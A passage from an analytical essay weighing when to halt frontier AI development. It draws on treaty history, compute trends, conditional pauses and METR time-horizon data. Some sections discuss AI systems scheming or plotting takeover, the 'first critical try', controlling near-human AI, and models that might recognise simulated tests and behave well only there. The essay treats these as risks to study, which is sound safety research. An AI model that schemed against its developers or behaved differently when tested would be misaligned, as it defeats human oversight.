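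A treaty on nuclear weapons took longer. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* begins its history of the treaty in November 1945, when the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission to eliminate the military use of atomic energy. An American plan for international ownership of all nuclear resources failed the following year. Ireland made the first UN proposal against the spread of nuclear weapons on 17 October 1958, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, and the General Assembly unanimously called for negotiations in December 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted rival drafts in 1965. They signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970.

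| Where the clock starts | Time to signature | Time to entry into force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First warning about CFCs, 1974 | About 13 years | 14 to 15 years |
| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | 28 months | 44 months |
| Ireland's first UN proposal, October 1958 | Nearly 10 years | Over 11 years |
| First US draft of the NPT, August 1965 | Nearly 3 years | 4½ years |

The last step, ratification, took 15 months for the Montreal Protocol and 20 months for the NPT. If the time horizon doubled every four months, AI could go from tasks that take two working days (16 hours) to month-long ones while countries were still ratifying a treaty. Over the whole 44 months, the horizon would double eleven times, reaching about sixteen working years.

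In Time's *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, cites the ozone hole as a threat that ended when the world "quickly came together". Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the hole was discovered, which is quick for a treaty. The first version only required a 50% cut in five substances by 1999, though, and the parties did not all phase out CFCs until 2010. Partial cuts helped because every tonne of CFCs kept out of the air did some good. Halving the number of unauthorised training runs would not be enough if a single run could produce superintelligence.

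Disputes that had little to do with the danger also delayed the NPT. For about three years the main obstacle was a plan for NATO allies to share a nuclear force, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. In August 1968, after the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, and the US Senate adjourned without voting on ratification. Similarly unrelated disputes could delay an AI halt that depends on Washington and Beijing.

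These comparisons could mislead in either direction. Both treaties eventually succeeded, so the comparisons leave out efforts that failed, like the American plan of 1946. But nobody negotiating about CFCs thought the world might end within eighteen months, and countries can move faster when they believe they have to. One government can also act without a treaty. Miotti recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, which forced the company to disable both. That required one government and one company, and it did not stop anyone else from training a similar model.

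In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* cited a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. A national law could meet that deadline, but a treaty that moved at the pace of the Montreal Protocol would take effect too late, even if governments had signed it on the day he spoke.

### The spread of chips, methods and weights

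A late halt could also fail because there would be too much to control. At present, inspectors would know where to look. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and that Nvidia designs most of the chips. The data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. He expects monitoring to get harder as algorithms improve and chips get smaller and more efficient. He warns that within a few years, the resources needed for superintelligence might become too small for anyone to monitor.

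MIRI's team cites an estimate that the computation needed for the same training result falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that occupies 100,000 chips today would need about 400 of the same chips in five years and about 15 in eight, just below the cluster size that MIRI's draft agreement would require people to declare. The estimate comes from past progress and may not hold that long, but it shows how chip monitoring could become less effective even if the number of chips stayed the same.

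Weights and published methods spread faster than hardware because they are easy to copy. A halt on training would leave existing copies in use, and their owners could keep adapting them where inspectors could not see. Keeping research secret and guarding weights closely would slow their spread, but would also make it harder for outsiders to know how far a laboratory had got.

The nuclear record supports this part of the argument. Four more countries built nuclear weapons between 1949 and 1964. According to the U.S. Department of State, earlier assumptions that nuclear materials were scarce and the technology was difficult had proved wrong. The NPT then aimed to stop weapons spreading to further states, but those that already had them made only a general promise to disarm. The world has so far survived this compromise because nuclear-armed states have avoided nuclear war, but Yudkowsky and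 Soares think it could not survive even one superintelligence.

Monitoring gets harder as chips and methods spread, and they spread largely independently of takeoff speed. If dangerous AI is twenty years away, they have twenty more years to spread, so someone who expects a slow and perfectly continuous takeoff could still want an early halt. Evidence against a fast takeoff would therefore weaken one argument for an early halt but would not remove the problem of monitoring.

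### How preparation shortens the response

Governments can do much of the work on an agreement before a warning signal appears, whereas the comparison between warning and response assumes that negotiations start afterward. In March 1985, two months before scientists published their paper on the ozone hole, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer committed countries to share information about CFCs and to regulate them if there was a clear scientific reason to. It also empowered UNEP to start negotiating a protocol. Burgess credits this groundwork with making immediate action possible. Without it, the response might have taken much longer than 28 months.

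Governments could similarly agree on a trigger now, register large clusters of chips, train inspectors and draft the law that would take effect when the trigger was met. If the only remaining step were to bring the clusters into declared facilities, for which MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days, the response would take about one doubling instead of eleven, at a doubling time of four months. This is a serious objection to the claim that a halt must begin before the signal, because perhaps only the preparations must begin that early.

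A prearranged trigger might also make agreement easier. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them to do so since childhood. Officials could choose a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone and practise what they would do when a model reached it. Yudkowsky thought that no two people would propose the same milestone, and that a proposer would also have to show how much time would remain after it was reached. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* makes a similar point about the AI researcher's "canaries", achievements that would warn of AGI as canaries once warned miners of gas. It argues that if the canaries do not leave ample time before AGI arrives, people should start worrying much sooner.

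Preparation does not remove political obstacles. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which would inspect countries under the NPT, already existed in 1957, but the treaty took another thirteen years because the superpowers disagreed about its terms. Preparation for the ozone treaty also took a long time, since UNEP's first plan for research and monitoring dates from 1977. A government that relies on preparation therefore has to start well before the signal, even if frontier training continues in the meantime. It also has to trust its successors to order the halt when hundreds of billions of dollars may be at stake.

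### The risk of halting too early

An early halt has to last longer than a late one. If developers will know how to build superintelligence safely by 2045, a halt that begins in 2027 must last eighteen years, while one that begins in 2035 must last ten. In each extra year, a government might withdraw or a company might cheat. Cheaper chips also weaken a halt over time, as do better algorithms unless the ban on algorithm research holds. An early halt that collapses could shorten the later warning period, because developers might return with more chips and run through several postponed doublings at once.

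International agreements can last, however, and sometimes become stricter. Governments repeatedly tightened the Montreal Protocol and added chemicals to its original list. The parties to the NPT extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it has 191 members, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT)*. Neither treaty required its members to give up a technology they expected to drive most of their economic growth, so an AI halt might be harder to maintain. Nobody has tried one, and there is no good evidence about how long it would last.

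A premature halt could also use up political support. If a government stopped frontier training and nothing alarming happened for five years, voters might conclude that the danger had never existed, even though a successful halt would look the same, and they would be more sceptical of the next warning. The mockery that turned Mowshowitz against the 2023 letter is a small example, though a letter is a much smaller step than a halt. Waiting has political risks too, because opposition to a halt may become harder to overcome as companies grow richer and more people depend on their products.

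Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, objects that alarm about extinction may drown out more sober debate, and that holding AI back could deprive people of tools against other disasters, such as vaccines for new viruses. An early halt would bring those losses sooner. This matters most to someone who thinks the danger is small, while someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares' view of the outcome would accept far greater losses to avoid halting too late.

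### Miotti's case for an immediate prohibition

Someone can accept nearly all of this argument and still want to ban only superintelligence, as Miotti (2026) does in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. He asks governments to act, in the words of the essay's standfirst, "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident that falls short of catastrophe and could prompt action. He also thinks that the chance to monitor AI is disappearing and that no technical method of controlling superintelligence is in sight.

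The reply in Persuasion says he believes AI is fast approaching "a sharp transition" to runaway superintelligence. He does expect superintelligence soon, but he argues that the window is closing because hardware is getting cheaper and algorithms are improving. These trends would close it even if progress were gradual, so the reply does not rebut this part of his case.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes a draft bill that is much narrower than a ban on frontier training. It would prohibit superintelligence but allow AI development for defence and economic competitiveness to continue. He argues that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. To show how quickly governments can move, he cites more than 70 British parliamentarians who called for a ban three days after an Anthropic engineer resigned with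 a public warning. However, their call was an appeal to the prime minister, and the bill still had to pass through Parliament.

Another supporter, former British defence secretary Des Browne, shares this urgency. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he argues that statecraft and luck only narrowly prevented nuclear disaster, even though people controlled the weapons, and that there would be no second chance with AI. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home, then build a coalition of states.

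An immediate ban of this kind would remove some of the delay. Countries would already have a treaty, a legal prohibition and, if they built one, a monitoring system, so they would not have to negotiate for years after a warning sign. But someone would still have to decide which training run came too close to superintelligence. Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control, and an inspector cannot observe that property in a system that does not yet exist. If Yudkowsky is right that people will argue about every sign until the end, they will also argue about whether a run is too close, and the ban could be in force for years without stopping the run that produces superintelligence.

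Computation limits would avoid the problem, since inspectors can count chips without agreeing on how close superintelligence is. But a limit low enough to leave a margin for surprises would also restrict some ordinary frontier training, so the ban would start to resemble an early halt. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Senator Sanders' call for both an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause would not require anyone to decide whether the next model was the dangerous one.

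## The argument from gradual progress to waiting for clearer signals

A pause like the one Sanders wants would begin while AI is still well short of superintelligence. Many researchers who fear an AI takeover would rather halt later. They expect capability to increase gradually, as Christiano does, and they think the last few years before superintelligence will offer better evidence of the danger and better tools for dealing with it. If they are right, a government that halts now uses up political support on years that matter less.

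### Why the later years may be worth more

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which looks for ways to get useful work out of AI systems that people can't fully trust. He asks what would happen if AI roughly matched people at software engineering, computer security and AI research for several years before far exceeding them. Hardly anyone would still doubt that AI mattered, so near-human AI might itself be the fire alarm that Yudkowsky says will never ring. Researchers could use these systems to work on alignment and monitor stronger ones. They could also study serious misbehaviour as it appeared and test remedies. Near-human systems might be misaligned too, but Shlegeris thinks people could probably control them.

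AI researcher Nora Belrose's main argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, is that alignment research needs feedback. She says nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers need to see AI misbehave, correct it and check whether the correction worked. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they wrote theory and ran toy experiments. In her view, this work achieved very little and may have spread misleading ideas. She expects a pause to return researchers to those conditions.

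The history gives her argument some support, but few people worked on alignment before 2020, which could explain the slow progress just as well as the weakness of the models does. Her argument is also somewhat weaker now, because she was objecting to a pause that would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, and a pause today would leave them far more capable systems to study.

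In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) suggests that time might become more valuable as AI improves. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so a year in which capable AI does most of the research could achieve much more than a year without it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

Carlsmith also estimates how much a year's delay must reduce the risk from misaligned AI to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at around 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers at once, the required reduction is roughly 1 percentage point when counting mainly people alive today, and 0.1 when counting the whole human future. Carlsmith thinks each year of delay could easily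 achieve this for a few years, but perhaps not for decades. Bostrom, considering only people alive today, concluded in 2026 that a delay of a few years at most would serve them. In his model this holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because the benefit of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls.

That reasoning favours starting a halt late. Suppose that people studying today's models could cut the risk by half a percentage point a year, and that capable AI systems doing the research later could cut it by three. A government able to sustain a halt for only four years would then cut the risk by two points if it started now and by twelve if it waited. These numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that the later systems would do honest work on alignment and that the government would still manage to stop in time.

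### Unused compute after a pause

An early pause might also make the eventual takeoff faster. If chip makers keep improving their chips while laboratories are barred from training larger models, computing power that nobody is allowed to use builds up. This "hardware overhang" all becomes available at once when the pause ends. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

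She takes this seriously because she attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to fast takeoffs. In a gradual takeoff, people can use well-tested AI from one generation to help align the next. After a jump, the new AI would be too far ahead of any AI they trusted for this to work. A pause that ended in a jump could therefore cause the catastrophic misalignment it was meant to prevent.

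Algorithmic improvements can also accumulate. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. The table combines this rate with Belrose's and assumes that a pause stops large training runs without slowing research on chips or algorithms.

| Length of pause | Gain from cheaper chips | Gain from better algorithms | Combined gain |
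| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 8 times | 14 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | About 180 times | About 720 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | About 33,000 times | About 520,000 times |

The last row is not a forecast, because researchers who couldn't run large experiments would find fewer improvements, and Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a pause. But algorithms contribute more than chips in every row, so a rule that only limited training runs would leave most of the overhang in place. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, says such a partial pause might end when companies find a way to scale up that the ban doesn't cover, or when the public decides that the advocates had "cried wolf". Progress might then be much faster than it would have been without the pause.

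MIRI's draft agreement would also restrict algorithm research, so this objection is weaker against it if inspectors could enforce that restriction. The size of the overhang also depends on why today's training runs aren't larger. If the price of chips limits them, cheaper chips will lead to much larger runs. If companies doubt that a bigger run would be profitable, or lack the engineers for it, cheaper chips matter less. Governments could also lift the limit in stages. Belrose agrees this would help, but doubts governments would keep to a careful schedule.

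Waiting for clearer signals leaves less time before better algorithms undermine a halt. Suppose a halt caps the size of the largest training runs, but every eight months better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given capability. If the cap is a thousandth of the computation needed for a dangerous system when the halt begins, algorithms take about 80 months to close the gap. If the cap is a quarter of that amount, they take 16 months. A late halt has much less room for imperfect enforcement, and might have to stop algorithm research almost immediately.

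### Conditional pauses

Under a conditional pause, developers may keep training more capable models until one shows an ability agreed to be dangerous. They must then stop until they can demonstrate that the danger will not arise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a broader family of rules that specify in advance what protections a developer needs if a model has a particular capability. These rules are a way to prepare for severe risks without slowing AI unnecessarily.

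One proposal from 2023 would test whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. If the model completed 80% of the component tasks with 80% reliability, its developer would have to pause. Supporters think this approach would attract more allies than an immediate halt, because it doesn't ask anyone to give up what they are already doing, and few people would defend building a system known to be very dangerous. They also expect the pause to last longer, because the evidence of danger will be easier to see. They concede that an unconditional rule would be simpler to explain and harder to game, and they would set the trigger low to reduce the chance of missing the danger.

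How low depends partly on how large a step one training run can produce. A test can catch only a model that already exists, so a developer must not be able to go from a model that passes to a fatal one in a single run. Let T be the level of capability that triggers the pause, D the dangerous level, and g the largest factor by which a new model exceeds the previous one. A model just below T passes the test, and its successor can reach at most g × T. The trigger is low enough only if

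g × T < D

If each model is at most four times as capable as the last, a trigger at a tenth of the dangerous level works, because the next model reaches no more than four tenths of that level. If a single training run can bring a hundredfold gain, the trigger has to be below a hundredth of the dangerous level, so the conditional pause may begin as early as an early halt would. Gradual progress keeps the gain from each model small, but regulators would still need some idea of the dangerous level, and nobody has measured it.

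A late trigger also has to leave time to respond. In the 2023 discussion, one supporter of a negotiated pause objected that a treaty takes years, so governments had to start work on it at once. He proposed a pause that would begin about two years later and last until there was a treaty. He added that models would probably set off the remaining alarms before it began, in which case a conditional pause would stop development sooner. Whether a conditional pause comes later than a scheduled one therefore depends on where the trigger is set and how fast models reach it.

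### Controlled takeoff or shutdown

A controlled takeoff is a plan to continue frontier research slowly under international supervision and to use AI to work on safety. Raymond Arnold, who writes on forums as Raemon, compares it with a global shutdown. Both plans begin by moving the world's advanced AI chips to places where inspectors can watch them. A shutdown then bans frontier training on those chips, though it might still allow people to run existing models.

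Arnold prefers a shutdown, although he considers a controlled takeoff much better than the present race. Many people support a controlled takeoff because they think a shutdown is politically impossible. He answers that both plans start with gathering up the chips, which would already be an enormous political achievement, and that world leaders worried enough to do that might be worried enough to stop. He also thinks a shutdown would be simpler to run. Inspectors in a controlled takeoff would have to tell safe training runs from slightly less safe ones, and companies might capture the agency that employed them. Either plan would relieve laboratories of the commercial pressure to release the next model, which he believes distorts their judgement about whether it is safe.

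The best reply is that a shutdown could end without having reduced the risk. New leaders might withdraw from it, the balance of power might shift, or states might learn to hide data centres. If the shutdown had also stopped most safety research, the world could then rush through the rest of the takeoff at about the same risk as before. Suppose governments can hold AI back for six years in total, and the passage from near-human AI to superintelligence would otherwise take three. Using up the six years before the passage begins would still leave it at three years, while spreading them over the passage would extend it to nine and give researchers near-human systems to work with throughout. The reply's proponent also accepted a short shutdown to prepare for a controlled takeoff.

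Another of Arnold's readers expected governments to continue their own projects even if they banned private research. He argued that most powerful people are over fifty and might accept a sizeable risk of extinction for a chance that superintelligence would keep them alive. Others doubted that officials think this way, or that they believe in radical life extension. There was less disagreement with a request that people say publicly if they support slower development only because they think a shutdown is impossible. Otherwise, a politician advised to proceed with caution may conclude that proceeding is safe.

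### Approving the next step

Carlsmith wants restraint to work in stages, with the same process repeated at each new level of capability. That process would have to stop dangerous work, let safety research continue, and approve the next level once developers could handle it. He thinks plans for an indefinite halt neglect the last two tasks.

He thinks this is fairly manageable within one country. Aviation and nuclear regulators already demand detailed safety cases without building aircraft or reactors themselves, and competing companies can show a regulator their secrets without showing one another. It is much harder between rival countries. If the United States asked an international body to approve a new model, the body might need to examine the country's most valuable algorithms. American officials would assume that any Chinese staff would pass the algorithms on, and that China would use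 them in a secret project. An indefinite halt avoids this difficulty because nobody has to evaluate the next model.

Secret projects also limit how long any halt can last. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in about 27 months, and one with a hundredth could do so in about 53. Carlsmith therefore thinks compute controls might hold for a few years, possibly longer, but he seriously doubts that a halt could last decades. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to use a halt to enhance human intelligence enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, which is one reason he would rather use AI.

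He is less pessimistic about whether rivals would want to slow down. In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Rushing looks better if the rival is rushing, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to a country's own risk of extinction, so it may prefer to hold back too, even without a treaty. This works only if both governments believe the danger is about that large, because one that thinks the risk is tiny will rush whatever the other does.

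Carlsmith still worries that a regime strong enough to restrain everyone could concentrate power dangerously, or give up a lead to authoritarian states. He supports "building the brakes" so that governments can halt AI development if the evidence gets worse. This is similar to preparing for a prearranged trigger, except that he expects governments to use the brakes repeatedly.

### The dispute over discontinuity

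All these plans assume that people can learn something useful from AI before it becomes superintelligent. Collier accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of rejecting that assumption without properly defending their position. They argue in their book that humanity gets only one chance to align superintelligence. She thinks this depends on superintelligence being so unlike present AI that studying present AI teaches us almost nothing, and that such a difference would require a sudden break in progress. Without one, she expects people to get several chances.

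Part of her evidence is that AI has followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend hardly any time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, and she thinks it has already spent plenty of time there. That counts against one of his forecasts about pace, but it doesn't show that methods that work between those two levels will also work above Einstein's.

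In his review of the same book, Shlegeris distinguishes two arguments for its conclusion. Both start from the claim that if someone built superintelligence using current methods, in a world like today's, everyone would die, and he has considerable sympathy with that claim. On the first argument, the world will still be like today's when superintelligence arrives, either because it arrives very soon or because weaker AI changes little beforehand. Shlegeris made this argument himself before he changed his mind about takeoff speeds. On the second, the world may be very different by then, with powerful AI in use for years and researchers much more experienced, but none of these differences will save us.

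He attributes the second argument to Yudkowsky and Soares and rejects its added premise. He thinks the years before superintelligence offer many chances to reduce the risk, and that most safety work should concentrate on using them. He still recommends their book to general readers as an introduction to misalignment, but complains that it says almost nothing about the premise he rejects.

This criticism is more precise than Collier's. Yudkowsky and Soares can deny that they need a discontinuity, but they need some reason to think that years of experience with near-human AI won't be enough. A discontinuity would be one reason, since it would remove those years. They could also believe that the problem is too hard to solve in that time, or that people will waste it.

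In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the novelist and alignment researcher Max Harms defends the book along these lines. He quotes an earlier wording of Collier's review, in which she called an intelligence explosion essential to the argument. In the published version, she refers to fast takeoff instead. Harms answers that the AI in the book's story can't improve itself much, and becomes vastly superintelligent only after it has taken control from people. He says the authors wrote it that way to avoid relying on an intelligence explosion.

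He also objects that continuous progress needn't be slow, and he sees no way to infer from gradual progress that people will get several chances. If astronomers discovered a killer asteroid too late to launch more than one mission, engineers would have a great deal of relevant knowledge about spacecraft but still only one attempt. Similarly, people may learn a lot from a weak AI that tries to seize power and fails, but they would still have no experience of an AI that could succeed.

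Collier and Harms are partly answering different questions. Harms is right that practice on weaker systems isn't another attempt at the one where failure would be fatal. Collier needs only the weaker claim that practice makes success on that attempt likely. Harms grants that studying weaker AI would help, and favours going slowly for that reason, but he doesn't accept that it would help enough.

### Three years with near-human AI

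A similar argument arose in the comments on *The Problem*, a summary by MIRI staff of the case against building superintelligence. Shlegeris thought the summary gave too little attention to the possibility of a long period with near-human AI. One of MIRI's defenders agreed with part of the criticism but asked whether three years of near-human AI would change the conclusion. Shlegeris answered that he would then consider an AI takeover about three times less likely. He put the overall chance of a takeover at about 35%, which is still enormous.

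MIRI's defender saw a practical choice between improving the odds during those three years and trying to secure a pause. He thought hopeful accounts of the three years were overconfident. He also thought many of the hopes were likely to fail together, so listing more of them added little. For instance, a civilisation too careless to control its AI systems may also be too careless to notice that AI-written safety research is wrong.

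Shlegeris said his objection didn't depend on what anyone should do. Even if the three years wouldn't save anyone, an argument that left them out would still be missing a step. He compared the omission to telling Americans that an invasion would come on the east coast when it might equally come on the west. The right defence budget may be the same in either case, but people can't judge the warning properly if it misdescribes the threat. His objection is fair, particularly since many of the book's critics think those years would make the situation manageable.

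Another participant gave a 60% chance that AI systems would rarely scheme, meaning deceive people in pursuit of hidden aims, until somewhat after they surpassed the best human experts at almost everything. He gave about a 35% chance that this would happen and that people would also have a decent amount of time with such systems, get them to do reasonable conceptual research, and successfully hand alignment work over to them. By his estimates, the later steps have about a 58% chance of going well if the first one does (0.35 divided by 0.6).

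These figures are personal judgements, and one reader asked what supported the 60%, but they help identify where people disagree. Someone who accepts the 60% but gives the later steps only a 10% chance gets 6% for the whole sequence. That person and the one who gave the figures could agree about how fast capability will grow and still disagree about whether to halt before the three years begin.

### Dragons and the first critical try

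Yudkowsky then denied that gradual progress solves the central problem of the first critical try, the first occasion on which people could not survive or correct a failure of alignment. A city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to defeat its army would face a similar problem. The keepers can gain years of experience while the dragon is small, but at some point they have to trust that what they learned from a harmless dragon still applies to one that could burn the city. They have to do this whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, and even if there are a hundred dragons growing at different rates.

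The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks gradual progress removes the critical try, but it is much less informative about the chance of failing. As Shlegeris replied, a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though Australia is a different place. Yudkowsky has to show that the change from weak AI to dangerous AI is the kind that makes methods that worked on weak AI fail.

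Shlegeris suggested looking at both the level of capability at which AI systems begin to plot against people and the level at which a plot could succeed.

| When plotting begins | What people could do |
| --- | --- |
| Well before AI could win | Catch weak systems plotting, try remedies and see which ones work |
| Well after AI could win | Get help with alignment from very capable systems that are not plotting |
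| At about the same level | Very little, because the first plot they see may succeed |

He saw no strong reason to expect the level of ability an AI needs to plot a takeover to be close to the level it needs to succeed, especially if developers are trying to prevent takeovers. Individual people, for example, are clever enough to plot against others but not to overpower humanity. He didn't consider his arguments very robust, and he admitted that experiments on plotting AI might go wrong in many ways.

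The speed of takeoff also determines how long people have to study failed plots. Suppose AI begins to plot at one eighth of the capability it needs to win. If capability doubles every year, people have three years. If it doubles every three months, they have nine months, which might be too short to find a remedy, test it properly and persuade every laboratory to adopt it.

Harms suggests why the two levels might coincide. An AI that can't take over gains nothing by trying, so it may not plan for a takeover or even think about one. The first system that puts a lot of effort into scheming could then be the first strong enough to succeed. He isn't sure this will happen, and he says his case doesn't depend on it. If it did happen, years of good behaviour in weaker systems would be poor evidence about the dangerous one, however smoothly capability had risen.

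Researchers can partly test this before the critical try by placing a weak model in a simulated setting where a takeover appears possible and seeing whether it attempts one. Bad behaviour would be informative in any model, but good behaviour would be less reassuring in a model clever enough that it might recognise the simulation.

### What gradual progress would leave unsettled

Suppose everyone agreed that progress would be gradual, and that near-human AI would be available and widely recognised for ten years. Shlegeris believes that Yudkowsky would still expect disaster, even if people spent that whole time using the AI to work on alignment. One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought he would give humanity noticeably better odds than today but still bet against it, because developers might not do what is needed to keep such systems safely under control for that long. Some of the necessary work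 may also be a sort of careful philosophical reasoning that AI companies aren't attempting and that AI can't easily do for them.

Another defender called ten years an emergency timetable, and thought that a civilisation which understood the stakes might sensibly take a thousand. Someone who agrees about the stakes could still reply that a thousand-year halt isn't achievable. If the best achievable agreement lasts ten years, its timing matters a great deal.

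The remaining disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker AI will carry over to AI that could take control, and whether people will use the available time well. Someone optimistic about both has good reason to wait for near-human systems before halting. Someone pessimistic about either would want to halt earlier, even if progress were very gradual. Knowing whether alignment methods that worked on one generation of models still work on the next, without changes made after something went wrong, would be more useful than graphs of capability, which can't settle the disagreement.

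### What companies did with their own triggers

A late trigger also has to work when developers have a lot to lose by obeying it. Several AI companies adopted if-then rules of their own, which provides some evidence on this.

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. But a company in a close race will seldom have a significant lead, so the new rule would rarely require it to pause when the pressure to rush is greatest.

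OpenAI kept its trigger, but reaching it didn't prevent a release. In September 2026 the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and began releasing it within days. A small group of testers received the full cyber abilities, while the public version refused advanced requests. The classification led to these restrictions, which may be a sensible way to reduce misuse by customers. They do less to reduce the risk that the model itself might act against its developers, since it still runs inside the company.

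Neither case directly tests a halt before superintelligence. A cyber threshold differs from a sign that people are about to lose control, and OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026 after serious incidents. The rules were also voluntary, so a company could rewrite them whenever it liked. Governments would face similar pressure if a rival country kept going, but a company could not weaken a legal trigger on its own just before it applied.

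## Capability measurements since 2020 and what each view predicted

A plan to halt AI development just short of the dangerous level works only if capability approaches that level in steps people can follow. Researchers have measured AI often enough since 2020 to check whether capability has risen that way so far. Christiano's view implies that each new record should land near the existing trend, although the trend may steepen. Yudkowsky's view is harder to check, because he declined to say what graphs of progress would look like before AI became dangerous. Smooth progress therefore favours Christiano, who predicted it, but some measures favour him much more than others.

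AI capability can depart from its earlier trend through a jump in level or a steeper slope. In a jump, one model lands far above the trend, and its successors improve from there at roughly the old pace. With a steeper slope, each model is still close to the one before, but capability rises faster from then on. A jump shortens the warning period all at once, while a steeper slope shortens it a little more every month.

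*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) compared models of many sizes and found that each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, by about 11%. Researchers could forecast a large model's loss from small ones, but not what it would be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability q, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right with probability q⁵, so a steady rise in q from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the score from 3% to 59%. These results fit both the gradual and the sudden view, since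 the loss fell smoothly but people still met abilities they hadn't forecast.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve.

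Forecasts based on that trend would have been far too slow within a year. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of three and a half minutes. Doubling every seven months from there would have given the best model of February 2026 a horizon of about two hours. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had a horizon of about twelve hours, which the old trend would not have reached until September 2027.

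No single release accounts for those nineteen months. The previous Opus model, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), though METR later corrected a mistake that had inflated recent figures by up to 20%. Even with the full 20% taken off that figure and every release in between ignored, the step up to Opus 4.6 would account for only about eight of the nineteen months. Most of the gap must have built up over earlier releases, so it mainly reflects a steeper trend.

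The steepness of the new slope depends on which models one includes. Poleg's *Old/New*, a dashboard of economic and technological trends, gives doubling times from METR's results file. The last row of the table comes from *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to early 2025, in the original paper | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| All models in the results file | About 188 days | 3.8-fold |
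| Models since 2023 | About 129 days | 7-fold |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR had some early evidence of this. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the original report noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported the estimate. The post puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. Later estimates from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are close to four months.

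A model's measured horizon also depends on the tasks used. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on METR's original set of tasks and 214 minutes on the larger set METR adopted in January 2026. The second figure is more than 50% higher, a difference as large as two months of progress at the faster rates.

Equal proportional gains in the time horizon may not reflect equal increases in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human working time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

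GPT-4's successors crossed that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so their progress probably looked faster than it was. The stretch can't explain later progress, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was already beyond it with a horizon of an hour. The horizon reached twelve hours with Opus 4.6 less than a year later, doubling about every 97 days.

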